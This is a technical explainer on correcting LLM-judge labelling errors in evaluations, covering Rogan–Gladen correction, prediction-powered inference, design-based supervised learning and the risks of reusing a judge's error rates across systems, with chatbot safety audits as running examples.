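Suppose that the auditor estimated the judge's error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses:

| Estimate | Its standard error | Shift in corrected rate per point of error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate (1,000 responses) | 1.0 points | 1.33 points | 21% |
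| Specificity (100 harmless responses) | 2.2 points | 1.20 points | 75% |
| Sensitivity (100 harmful responses) | 4.0 points | 0.13 points | 3% |

The corrected rate has a standard error of 3.0 points, so its 95% interval is about 10% ± 6 points, compared with 12.5% ± 2 points for the uncorrected rate. Because most responses are harmless, three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, even though the auditor knows specificity more precisely than sensitivity. Having the judge label a million more responses would narrow the interval only to about ± 5 points.

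The same problem was worse in the HIV survey in East Africa. Edwards and colleagues correct its flagged rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so a simple interval runs from below zero to nearly 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating specificity, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

A better division of the reference labels helps. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot of, for example, ten harmful and ten harmless responses to get rough error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels using an approximation that works best for accurate judges:

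harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1/flagged rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate)

In the running example, this ratio is 7 × √(0.05/0.20) = 3.5, or about 156 harmless and 44 harmful responses out of 200. This mix narrows the interval from ± 5.9 to ± 5.2 points. The auditor can choose the mix only when drawing from responses that someone has already labelled.

### When correction makes the estimate worse

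Correcting a rate removes bias but adds noise, and the added noise can be larger than the bias removed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* credits Greiner (2003) with showing that a corrected rate can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected one. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, and its square root is a typical size for the total error.

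In the running example, correction with 100 reference labels of each kind slightly increases the total error. The uncorrected rate has a bias of 2.5 points and a standard error of 1.0, so its typical error is 2.7 points. The corrected rate has almost no bias, but its typical error is 3.0 points. Correction reduces the total error only with more than about 130 labels of each kind. If the true rate were 20%, this judge's errors would cancel, so correction would add noise without removing any bias. If the true rate were 1%, the uncorrected rate would be off by nearly 5 points, and correction would clearly be worthwhile.

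The auditor doesn't know the true rate, so the uncorrected rate's lower average error in some cases isn't a good reason to skip the correction. The usual interval around the uncorrected 12.5% would contain the true 10% in only about a third of such audits. The corrected interval is wide, but the share of audits in which it contains the true rate is much closer to the stated 95%.

Auditors could instead use the same labelling time to measure the rate directly, without a judge. A random sample of 200 hand-labelled responses would give 10% ± 4.2 points, which is more precise than the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues compare the variances of the two approaches, assuming the judge can label an unlimited number of responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for there to be any true rate at which correction is more precise. At 90%, correction is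 more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If only 1% of responses are harmful, both must be above 99% for correction to be more precise.

On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, none of the seven language-model judges tested was accurate enough to improve on hand labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that when the hand labels come from the audit itself, combining them with the judge's labels is usually more precise than this correction.

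### An interval that allows for small samples

A small validation sample can make a judge look perfect. If the sample contains ten harmful responses and the judge catches 80% of such responses in general, it will catch all ten about 11% of the time. Its estimated sensitivity is then exactly 1, and the variance formula includes no uncertainty about that estimate.

The interval from Lee and colleagues, based on earlier work by Lang and Reiczigel, avoids this by adding imaginary observations. It adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each set of reference labels, harmful and harmless, and about two flagged and two passed responses to the audit. The formula also shifts the centre of the interval slightly. For the running example with 100 reference labels of each kind, the interval is 2.6% to 15.3%.

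In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 reference labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate tested. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the rate where the judge's errors cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate how often people preferred each of six models. They repeatedly set aside a random 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors and tested the correction on the rest. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

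These tests support the formula when the judge's error rates come from the same model's responses. They provide little evidence about reusing the error rates for another model, because each random 10% came from the comparisons that the correction was then applied to. In a further simulation, Lee and colleagues varied the true rate in the validation sample while keeping the audit's true rate at 50%. Unlike the alternatives, their correction remained unbiased. But they kept the simulated judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

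### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

A developer may only need to know whether a system's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the correction to test this in *Noisy but Valid*. They start by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and pass the system only if the judge's labels provide strong evidence that the rate is lower.

The test first translates the limit into a flagged rate, which is the false positive rate plus J times the limit. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the flagged rate and in the judge's two error rates. With the judge from the running example, 1,000 responses and 100 reference labels of each kind, a test at the 5% level works out as follows:

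| Limit on the true rate | Expected flagged rate at the limit | The system passes if its flagged rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 2.0% |

The chatbot with a flagged rate of 12.5% would pass the first test. A chatbot that never gave a harmful response would pass the second test only about half the time, because the judge would still flag about 5% of its responses, and it would almost never pass the third. But hand-labelling 59 randomly chosen responses and finding them all harmless would show with 95% confidence that the chatbot's rate of harmful responses is below 5%.

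Feng and colleagues prove that, even when the judge's error rates are estimated, the chance of passing an unsafe system is at most the chosen level, such as 5%, plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They describe this as control of that chance, which slightly overstates the result. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when validation samples are very small or failures are rare. The ten harmful responses that the judge happened to catch would be a problem here too, because overestimating sensitivity makes the test too lenient.

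The experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies. When the judge was accurate, the test was much better than hand labels alone at passing systems that deserved to pass, but it was worse when the judge was inaccurate. It never did as well as a version given the judge's exact error rates, so a good part of the lost performance comes from having to estimate them. The paper also warns against choosing a judge and estimating its error rates on the same labels, since the judge that scores best may do so partly by chance.

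### Error rates borrowed from another system

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later system saves a lot of labelling, but it can go wrong when the mix of cases changes. The problem is well known in medicine, where it is called spectrum bias. A test developed on seriously ill patients and healthy volunteers looks more accurate than it will be in a clinic, where many patients have early disease and others have conditions that resemble it. Sensitivity depends on the mix of cases among people who have the disease, and specificity on the mix among people who do not.

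A judge's sensitivity depends on the mix of harmful responses in the same way. The earlier judge catches 95% of blatantly dangerous instructions and half of subtly wrong medical advice. If two-thirds of a chatbot's harmful responses are blatant and the rest are subtle, the judge's sensitivity is 0.80. If only a third are blatant in the next version, sensitivity falls to 0.65. If both versions have a true rate of 10% and the judge's specificity is 0.95, the judge flags 11% of the new version's responses. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 8%, so the new version would look safer only because its harmful responses were harder to detect.

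Error rates can change even when the same people take the same test. *Are we validly assessing major depression disorder risk and associated factors*, a study of mothers in home-visiting programmes, used a short depression questionnaire whose sensitivity and specificity differed before and after birth. Earlier work by the same researchers found that ignoring this difference considerably biased the estimated prevalence of depression, while using separate error rates for the two periods left almost no bias.

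The size of the error from borrowed rates follows from the decomposition for systems A and B. B's flagged rate is what it would have been with A's error rates, plus the differential part:

flagged rate of B = (1 − specificity on A) + J on A × true rate of B + differential part

Correcting B with A's error rates subtracts the first term and divides the rest by J on A:

corrected rate of B = true rate of B + differential part / J on A

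Correcting both systems with A's error rates gives the right rate for A but the wrong one for B, so the gap between them is wrong by the full error in B's rate. In the earlier example of two equally harmful systems, this widened the false gap from 4.5 points to 4.5/0.75 = 6 points. Correcting B with its own error rates would have given its true rate, (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70 = 10%.

Correcting with borrowed error rates therefore reverses the shrinkage of the true gap but enlarges the part of the gap caused by the classifier's error rates differing between the two systems. If the systems have the same true rate, there is no true gap to shrink, so the correction can only make the estimate worse. It can also do so when the true rates differ. With a true rate of 20% for B, the true gap was 10 points and the uncorrected gap 11.5, but the correction would raise the estimate to 15.3. The correction also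 doesn't guard against a false finding, because it divides the gap and its standard error by the same J, which leaves the gap's statistical significance unchanged.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the same bias and show that borrowed error rates reverse the order of two agents if the worse agent's bias exceeds the better agent's by more than the true difference between them. In an analysis they cite, three judges of web-browsing tasks had a sensitivity to success of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. Correcting each agent with error rates from the others gave errors ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and longer tasks may be harder to judge for reasons other than length.

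One simulation of four agents corrected every agent's success rate with the same pair of error rates, estimated with no sampling error. One agent's corrected rate was still off by 24.5 points, and none of the 250 runs recovered the correct ranking. The researchers chose how strongly the judge's errors varied between agents, so the size of these errors is not typical. The simulation does show that a larger validation sample cannot fix the correction if the sample comes from agents on which the judge has different error rates. In Li's data on real coding agents, reusing the error rates from an agent's old version for its new version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

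### Corrected comparisons with the wrong sign

James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests borrowed error rates on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions in four subjects and explained their reasoning. LLM judges saw the question and the reasoning, but not the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key.

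Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to compare the models. One correction applied the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models, as a developer might do when a new model arrives and only the old one has reference labels. The other used each model's own error rates and needed twice as many labels. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points was:

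| Subject | True lead | Uncorrected | Corrected with Qwen's error rates (95% interval) | Corrected with each model's own (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) |

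In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the correction with borrowed error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Because J was only 0.38 on Qwen's answers, borrowing Qwen's error rates should understate Gemma's accuracy by about 46 points, by the proof above. The correction gave Gemma an accuracy of 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 77%.

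Some of this may reflect a difference in definitions. The judge assessed the reasoning, but the reference label depended only on the answer, so rejecting a correct answer for poor reasoning counted as a judge error. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which would make sense if the other quarter had poor explanations. A developer correcting these scores would have reached the same false conclusion whether or not the definitions explain the errors.

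Using each model's own error rates avoided the false certainty, but the intervals were 26 to 116 points wide. Crayton's correction for each prompt was likewise too imprecise to use. The law results also show that a correct comparison can be misleading. The judge had put both models' accuracy at 70% or more when it was really just over 30%, but the two errors happened to cancel, so the uncorrected lead was almost exactly right.

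Fiedler's simulations varied J more systematically, using two models whose true rates differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 on the first model and 0.6 on the second, correcting both rates with the first model's error rates produced more bias than not correcting them, and the intervals contained the true difference less often.

Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. The first is the size of J for each model, since a small J magnifies every error. The second is the difference in J between the models, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models should not share error rates, but an interval that includes zero does not by itself justify sharing them. Fiedler also asks authors to report sensitivity and specificity with intervals, to say which model's responses the reference labels came from, and to weaken their claims when the checks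 give poor results.

ΔJ is a weak warning sign, even on Fiedler's own data. Across the four subjects and two judges, the interval from borrowed error rates missed the true lead in six of eight cases, but ΔJ was clearly different from zero in only two of them, both in biology. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 64% on Gemma's answers and 80% on Qwen's, a difference well outside the margin of error. But its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma's answers, so the two differences partly cancelled in J.

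Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem in four of the six cases. An earlier example shows the same problem without any sampling error. Two equally vulnerable chatbots had measured rates of 46% and 60%, and J was 0.60 for both. Correcting both rates with the first chatbot's error rates would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23, even though ΔJ is zero.

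### Adjusting error rates for features of the response

If a judge makes more mistakes on long responses, the auditor can estimate separate error rates for short and long ones, correct each group's rate, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the new system's responses. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method, and Ameur and colleagues prove that it gives the right rate under three conditions. The judge must be equally likely to mislabel responses with the same features and the same true label, whichever system produced them. Its J must not be zero for any kind of response the new system gives, and the reference labels must include both successes and failures of each kind.

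The method would work on systems A and B if response length fully explained why the judge errs more on B. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of short harmless responses and 15% of long ones from either system, and that length doesn't affect its sensitivity. If one in six of A's harmless responses is long, the judge's specificity on A is 0.95. If seven in twelve of B's are long, its specificity on B is 0.90. Correcting short and long responses separately with A's labels would give the true rate of 10% for both systems. But a sample of 100 harmless responses from A would contain only about 17 long ones, and the error rate estimated from those 17 would be applied to more than half of B's responses.

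Each added feature makes the shortage worse. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents' records and sorted them into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 reference labels, only 21% of the new agent's records fell in groups with at least five successes and five failures, and the average error in the corrected rate was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to 80% and the error fell to 7.7 points. Combining the judge's labels with a random hand check of 12% of the new agent's own records kept the error at about 2 points.

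One recommendation for groups without enough labels is to report a range. In one example, the validation sample did not cover long records, which made up 20% of an agent's records. The true success rate could be anywhere from 44.5%, if all the long records were failures, to 64.5%, if all were successes. The correct figure was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short records to the long ones gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

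A statistical model can share information between similar responses instead of sorting them into groups. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for rankings with a method called ANCHOR. It gives each AI model a score, and the difference between two models' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. An LLM judge's preference depends on the same difference, multiplied by a number for how strongly that judge responds to it, plus a bias that depends on features of the two responses. ANCHOR learns the multiplier and the bias from older models that both people and LLM judges have compared. It can then estimate a new model's score from the LLM judges' comparisons alone.

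Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on Chatbot Arena data covering 20 models. The data included 23,284 comparisons by humans and about 188,000 by language-model judges. They treated each model in turn as new and hid its human comparisons. ANCHOR placed the new model within 0.55 ranks of its correct position on average, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. Its typical error in the score was 0.18, compared with 0.29 for a method that pooled human and judge comparisons as if they were equivalent.

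This is better evidence for borrowing than the simulations provide, because the models and the human votes were real. But ANCHOR ranks models by human preference and does not estimate how often a system does something harmful. It also assumes that the measured features capture everything about a new model that biases the judge. Li's coding judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents even on the same problem, and an auditor who adjusted only for the type of problem would miss that bias. More judge comparisons would not help, because ANCHOR uses only the older models to estimate how the judges' preferences relate to people's.

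## Correcting a rate with hand-labelled differences

An auditor who can hand-label a random sample of the outputs under audit can correct the flagged rate without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The sample shows how far the judge's labels are from the reference labels on average, and adding that difference to the flagged rate removes the bias:

corrected rate = flagged rate + average of (reference label − judge's label) in the sample

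A harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Subtracting the judge's label from the human label gives +1 for each miss, −1 for each false positive and 0 for each correct label. Suppose that the judge in the running example labels 100,000 responses instead of 1,000, with the same true rate of 10%, and that people label a random 200 of them. On average, those 200 contain 4 misses and 9 false positives, so the average difference is (4 − 9)/200, or −2.5 points. Adding this to the judge's rate of 12.5% gives a corrected rate of 10%.

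This correction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. It needs no assumption about how the judge's errors arise, because a random sample contains the same mix of errors as the whole audit, apart from chance. It therefore works even when the errors depend on a response's length, style or topic, or on the system that wrote it.

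In the earlier example of differential error, systems A and B were equally harmful, but the judge flagged 12.5% of A's responses and 17% of B's. A random hand-labelled sample of B's responses would contain, on average, 9% false positives and 2% misses. Subtracting the difference of 7 points gives B a corrected rate of 10%. The auditor needs labels from both systems, because correcting B with A's average difference of 2.5 points would give 14.5% and leave the false gap of 4.5 points unchanged.

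The sample also has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If people checked only flagged responses, they would find that 36% were false positives, and the "corrected" rate would be 12.5% − 36%, or −23.5%. An auditor who checks more flagged responses than passed ones can still use the method by weighting the differences, as in any stratified sample.

Survey statisticians call this design double sampling. They take a cheap measurement of everyone in a sample, then measure a random subsample more accurately. Neyman described the method in 1938, and Tenenbein applied it to misclassified yes-or-no data in 1970. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) credits Chaganty and colleagues with using an equivalent method in 2018 to correct automatic scores for generated text. With the metrics of the time, their method made human labels only about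 10% more efficient.

### Tuning the correction

Plain PPI can give a less precise estimate than the hand labels alone. If the true rate in the running example were 1%, the judge would produce about five false positives for every harmful response, and the PPI estimate would have about five times the variance of the hand-label estimate.

A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ:

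corrected rate = true rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate elsewhere − flagged rate in the sample)

With λ = 0, this is the estimate from the hand labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. Suppose the random 200 include 32 flagged responses (16%), of which 20 are harmful, and 168 passed ones, of which 4 are harmful. The hand labels alone give a rate of 24/200, or 12%. But the judge flagged only 12.5% of the other responses, so the sample probably contains too many harmful ones. Plain PPI subtracts the whole 3.5-point difference between the flag rates and gives 8.5%, which is too low. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 12% − 0.6 × 3.5, or 9.9%.

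The best λ is roughly the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of passed responses that are, which in this sample is 20/32 − 4/168, or 0.60. It should be somewhat lower if the sample is a large part of the audit. For yes-or-no labels, using the full difference as λ gives the same corrected rate as applying the sample's precision and negative predictive value to the whole audit. Adding 62.5% of the flagged responses to 2.4% of the passed ones gives 9.9% of all responses.

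### Comparison with Rogan–Gladen

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, although a random sample also gives a direct estimate of the share of harmful responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that the formula loses precision as a result. In large samples, plain PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve with these yes-or-no labels.

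For the running example with 200 random hand labels, the paper's formulas give these 95% margins of error, in percentage points:

| Method | 1,000 responses in the audit | 100,000 responses in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ± 4.2 | ± 4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 5.4 | ± 4.5 |
| Plain PPI | ± 4.2 | ± 3.5 |
| PPI++ | ± 3.3 | ± 3.0 |

The differences were larger in the paper's simulations, which used judges with sensitivities and specificities of 0.6 to 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, which was only 0.2.

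The paper also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each. A random 10% of the votes served as hand labels, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judged the rest. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But the 41 to 49 hand labels alone would give intervals only 23 to 26 points wide by the textbook formula. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their labels added little or nothing.

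Rogan–Gladen is still the right choice when the reference labels come from outside the audit and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings. Suppose the only labels are for 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from an earlier project. The judge misses 20 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5 of the harmless ones, so its flagged rate is 7.5 points below the true rate in that sample. PPI would add those 7.5 points to the audit's flagged rate of 12.5% and estimate 20%, which is too high because harmful responses are far more common in the labelled sample than in the audit. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct rate of 10%.

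### How many labels a judge is worth

The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its labels and the reference labels. If the judge labels far more outputs than people do, PPI++ makes each hand label count for 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. For yes-or-no labels:

ρ² = J² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / [flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate)]

In the running example, ρ² is 0.5625 × 0.09/0.109, or 0.46, so each hand label counts for about 1.9. An auditor with 200 hand labels and a very large audit gets the precision of about 370. If the audit contains only 1,000 responses, the factor falls to 1.6. The correlation also depends on how common the behaviour is:

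| True rate | ρ² | Worth of each hand label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.01 labels |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.1 labels |
| 10% | 0.46 | 1.9 labels |
| 50% | 0.58 | 2.4 labels |

This judge is therefore almost useless for rare behaviours, even after the best possible correction, again mainly because its specificity is too low. At a true rate of 1%, raising specificity from 95% to 99.9% would increase the worth of each hand label from 1.1 to 3.4.

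A judge can agree closely with the reference labels and still be useless. If 1% of responses are harmful and a judge flags a random 1%, it agrees with the reference labels 98% of the time and its flagged rate is correct on average, but ρ is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

When two systems are compared on the same inputs, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their reference labels and the difference in the judge's labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) ranks automatic metrics for machine translation by the square of this correlation. A squared correlation of 0.4 means that an auditor can reach the same precision with about 40% fewer hand labels. Even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save labels, because λ can be negative.

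Testing both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient in six translation datasets, but adding the judge's labels to the hand labels can help only a little. In Li's paired comparisons of agents, it narrowed the intervals by about 5%.

### Judges no more accurate than the system under test

Developers most want to save hand labels when they evaluate a new system that is better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that the savings from any correction are limited then. If the judge's labels are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and correction can at most halve the number of hand labels needed.

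Suppose that an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks and the judge labels 90% of its outputs correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the agent has failures. In the best case, all of the judge's mistakes are false alarms, so it rejects every failure and an equal number of successes. Only half of its rejections are then correct, ρ² is 0.44, and each hand label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If half of the judge's mistakes are missed failures instead, ρ² is 0.20 and each hand label is worth only 1.25.

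The proof covers every unbiased estimator that uses a random sample of yes-or-no reference labels and yes-or-no verdicts from the judge, and does not model how either depends on the prompt. PPI++ is the best of these estimators. When the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI++ only, and show that this limit rises as the judge improves relative to the system. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could make each label as useful as up to four.

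In a safety audit, the system's success rate is the share of its responses that are safe. If a chatbot is safe 99.9% of the time, any judge that mislabels more than one response in a thousand has an accuracy below the chatbot's success rate, so the limit of two applies to most audits of rare behaviour. It does not apply to the running example, because the judge mislabels 6.5% of responses, fewer than the 10% that are harmful. The more general limit for this example is 2/0.65, or about 3.1, well above the 1.9 that the judge achieves.

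Dorner and colleagues calculated how far a model's verdicts could, at best, reduce the number of hand labels needed. They did this for models judging one another on MMLU and for GPT-4 judging six chatbots on MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions. Yes-or-no verdicts at most halved the number of labels, except when the judges available at the time assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU, the reduction was often far smaller. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer helped, but the reduction was still less than half when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, so it still applies to better judges if the systems improve just as fast.

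The main exception is a task that is much easier to check than to do. A judge that runs code or looks up a booking may be far more accurate than the agent it assesses. Stratified sampling can also help, but adding PPI to it rarely more than doubled the value of a label in the reported tests.

### Correcting a regression

Auditors often want to know more than a single rate, such as whether a chatbot gives more harmful responses in some languages than in others after accounting for topic. Answering that question requires a regression with the judge's label as the outcome. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the correction to regressions with design-based supervised learning (DSL).

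People first label a random sample in which each output has a known, non-zero chance of selection, π. A statistical model then learns to predict the reference label from the judge's label and other features of the output. To prevent a response's own label from influencing its prediction, DSL splits the data into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. It then replaces every label with a *pseudo-outcome*:

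pseudo-outcome = prediction + (R/π) × (reference label − prediction)

R is 1 for outputs that people have checked and 0 for the rest, so the pseudo-outcome for an unchecked output equals its prediction. The auditor then runs the ordinary regression on the pseudo-outcomes.

Suppose the model predicts 1 (harmful) for five harmless responses, and people check one of the five at random (π = 0.2). The four unchecked responses keep the value 1. The checked one gets 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4, because its correction is multiplied by five to represent all five responses. A value of −4 makes no sense as a label for that response, but the five values add up to zero, which is the correct number of harmful responses.

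R/π averages 1, so the prediction cancels out of the formula on average, however bad it is. Poor predictions widen the regression's confidence intervals, but in large samples they do not bias the results, even if the judge makes more mistakes on one language than another. DSL reduces to plain PPI when the regression estimates only an overall rate, every output has the same chance of being selected for hand-labelling, and the prediction is the judge's label.

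Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 sets of about 500 texts, using the language model Flan-UL2 as the judge. Each estimate of how common a category was used 100 hand labels. Three of the results show how much the benefit varies:

| Task | Judge's accuracy | Typical error, judge alone | Typical error, hand labels alone | Typical error, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 points | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
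| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 points | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 points | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |

For misinformation, the DSL estimate was as precise as one from about 135 hand labels. For toxicity, the judge was so poor that DSL was barely better than using the hand labels alone. For emotion, the uncorrected labels gave the smallest error, but their 95% intervals contained the correct share only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for DSL.

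DSL corrects labels that serve as the outcome of a regression. It was not designed for labels that mark the groups being compared, such as inferred race. It also requires the outputs under study to be available when people choose which ones to label, so it cannot apply labels from an old system to a new one. Finally, it depends on the experts' labels being correct.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared DSL with PPI on four datasets: product reviews, misinformation, biographies and offensive language in German. Four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled the texts. The researchers ran a regression with four explanatory variables and measured how far each method's results were from those obtained using expert labels for every text.

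On average across the datasets, PPI had a smaller error than expert labels alone, and DSL usually had a clearly smaller error than PPI. On the misinformation data, however, DSL had a larger error than both at every sample size. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including failures of the fitting procedure, and found no property of the dataset that predicted the problem. They suspect that dividing by the probability of selection makes DSL unstable. Until someone explains the result, an auditor who uses DSL should compare its estimate with the estimate from the hand labels alone.

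### Wrong conclusions and missed effects

Social scientists use language models as judges on a large scale, which makes it possible to count how often labelling errors change a conclusion. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from human labels for the whole dataset.

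GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Averaging the two kinds of case gives an overall error rate of 31%, which is about the lowest of any model, while the smallest models were wrong half the time.

Researchers can also get the result they want by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened for 70%. Baumann and colleagues call all of these errors "LLM hacking", deliberate or not.

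They then gave each analysis between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Confidence-driven inference, a correction similar to DSL that has people label the texts on which the model seems most likely to be wrong, lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Using 100 human labels without the model gave a false positive rate of about 10%.

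The corrections missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels did, and in some cases their miss rate was 60 percentage points higher. This is mostly because their intervals include the uncertainty about the judge's errors and are therefore wider. An effect counted as real if it was significant with human labels for the whole dataset, often thousands of texts, and 100 human labels plus a mediocre judge cannot detect all of those effects. The uncorrected analysis detects more of them because it ignores the uncertainty about the judge's errors, which is also why it reports so many false ones. Baumann and colleagues suggest the uncorrected mixture for studies where missing real effects is the greater concern, but with a false positive rate of 30%, a significant result would be weak evidence.

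On average, human labels alone did better than any correction, with an overall error rate of about 20% at 1,000 labels. In theory, a well-tuned correction should never do worse than the hand labels alone when the sample is large. In practice, the correction has to estimate λ or a prediction model from the same few labels, and those estimates can be poor. The study tested no judges stronger than GPT-4o and Qwen3, and stronger ones should miss fewer effects after correction.

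### Small samples

Corrections based on differences are least reliable when there are few labels. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found their regressions unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Estimating a simple average takes fewer labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) adapted PPI++ to small samples by making λ depend less on a noisy estimate from the labels. In about 3.7 million simulated tests with no real difference, the false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random human labels per system or condition and treats 15 as the minimum.

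The same simulations show that a high agreement score does not remove the need for correction. With uncorrected ratings on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. This is probably because when a judge makes little random error, even a small systematic bias becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but one configuration with a kappa of 0.81 still had a false positive rate of about 37%.

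Arawjo demonstrates the problem on 860 essays by students learning English, written on four topics. Trained raters had scored all of the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also scored the essays, and their average scores agreed well with the raters' scores on a sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). But the models overrated essays on one topic, "being busy", by 0.15 points on average and slightly underrated those on distance learning. The models' uncorrected scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002).

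With PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of which essays had human scores, and the corrected test found a difference in 15 of them, the expected 5%. The judges' scores made the 30 human scores per topic about as informative as 47.

Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and preferably at least 0.4. In the simulations, when ρ² was 0.4, each hand label was as informative as about 1.6 labels without the judge. By Arawjo's rule, the judge in the running example is worth using when 10% of responses are harmful but not when 1% are.

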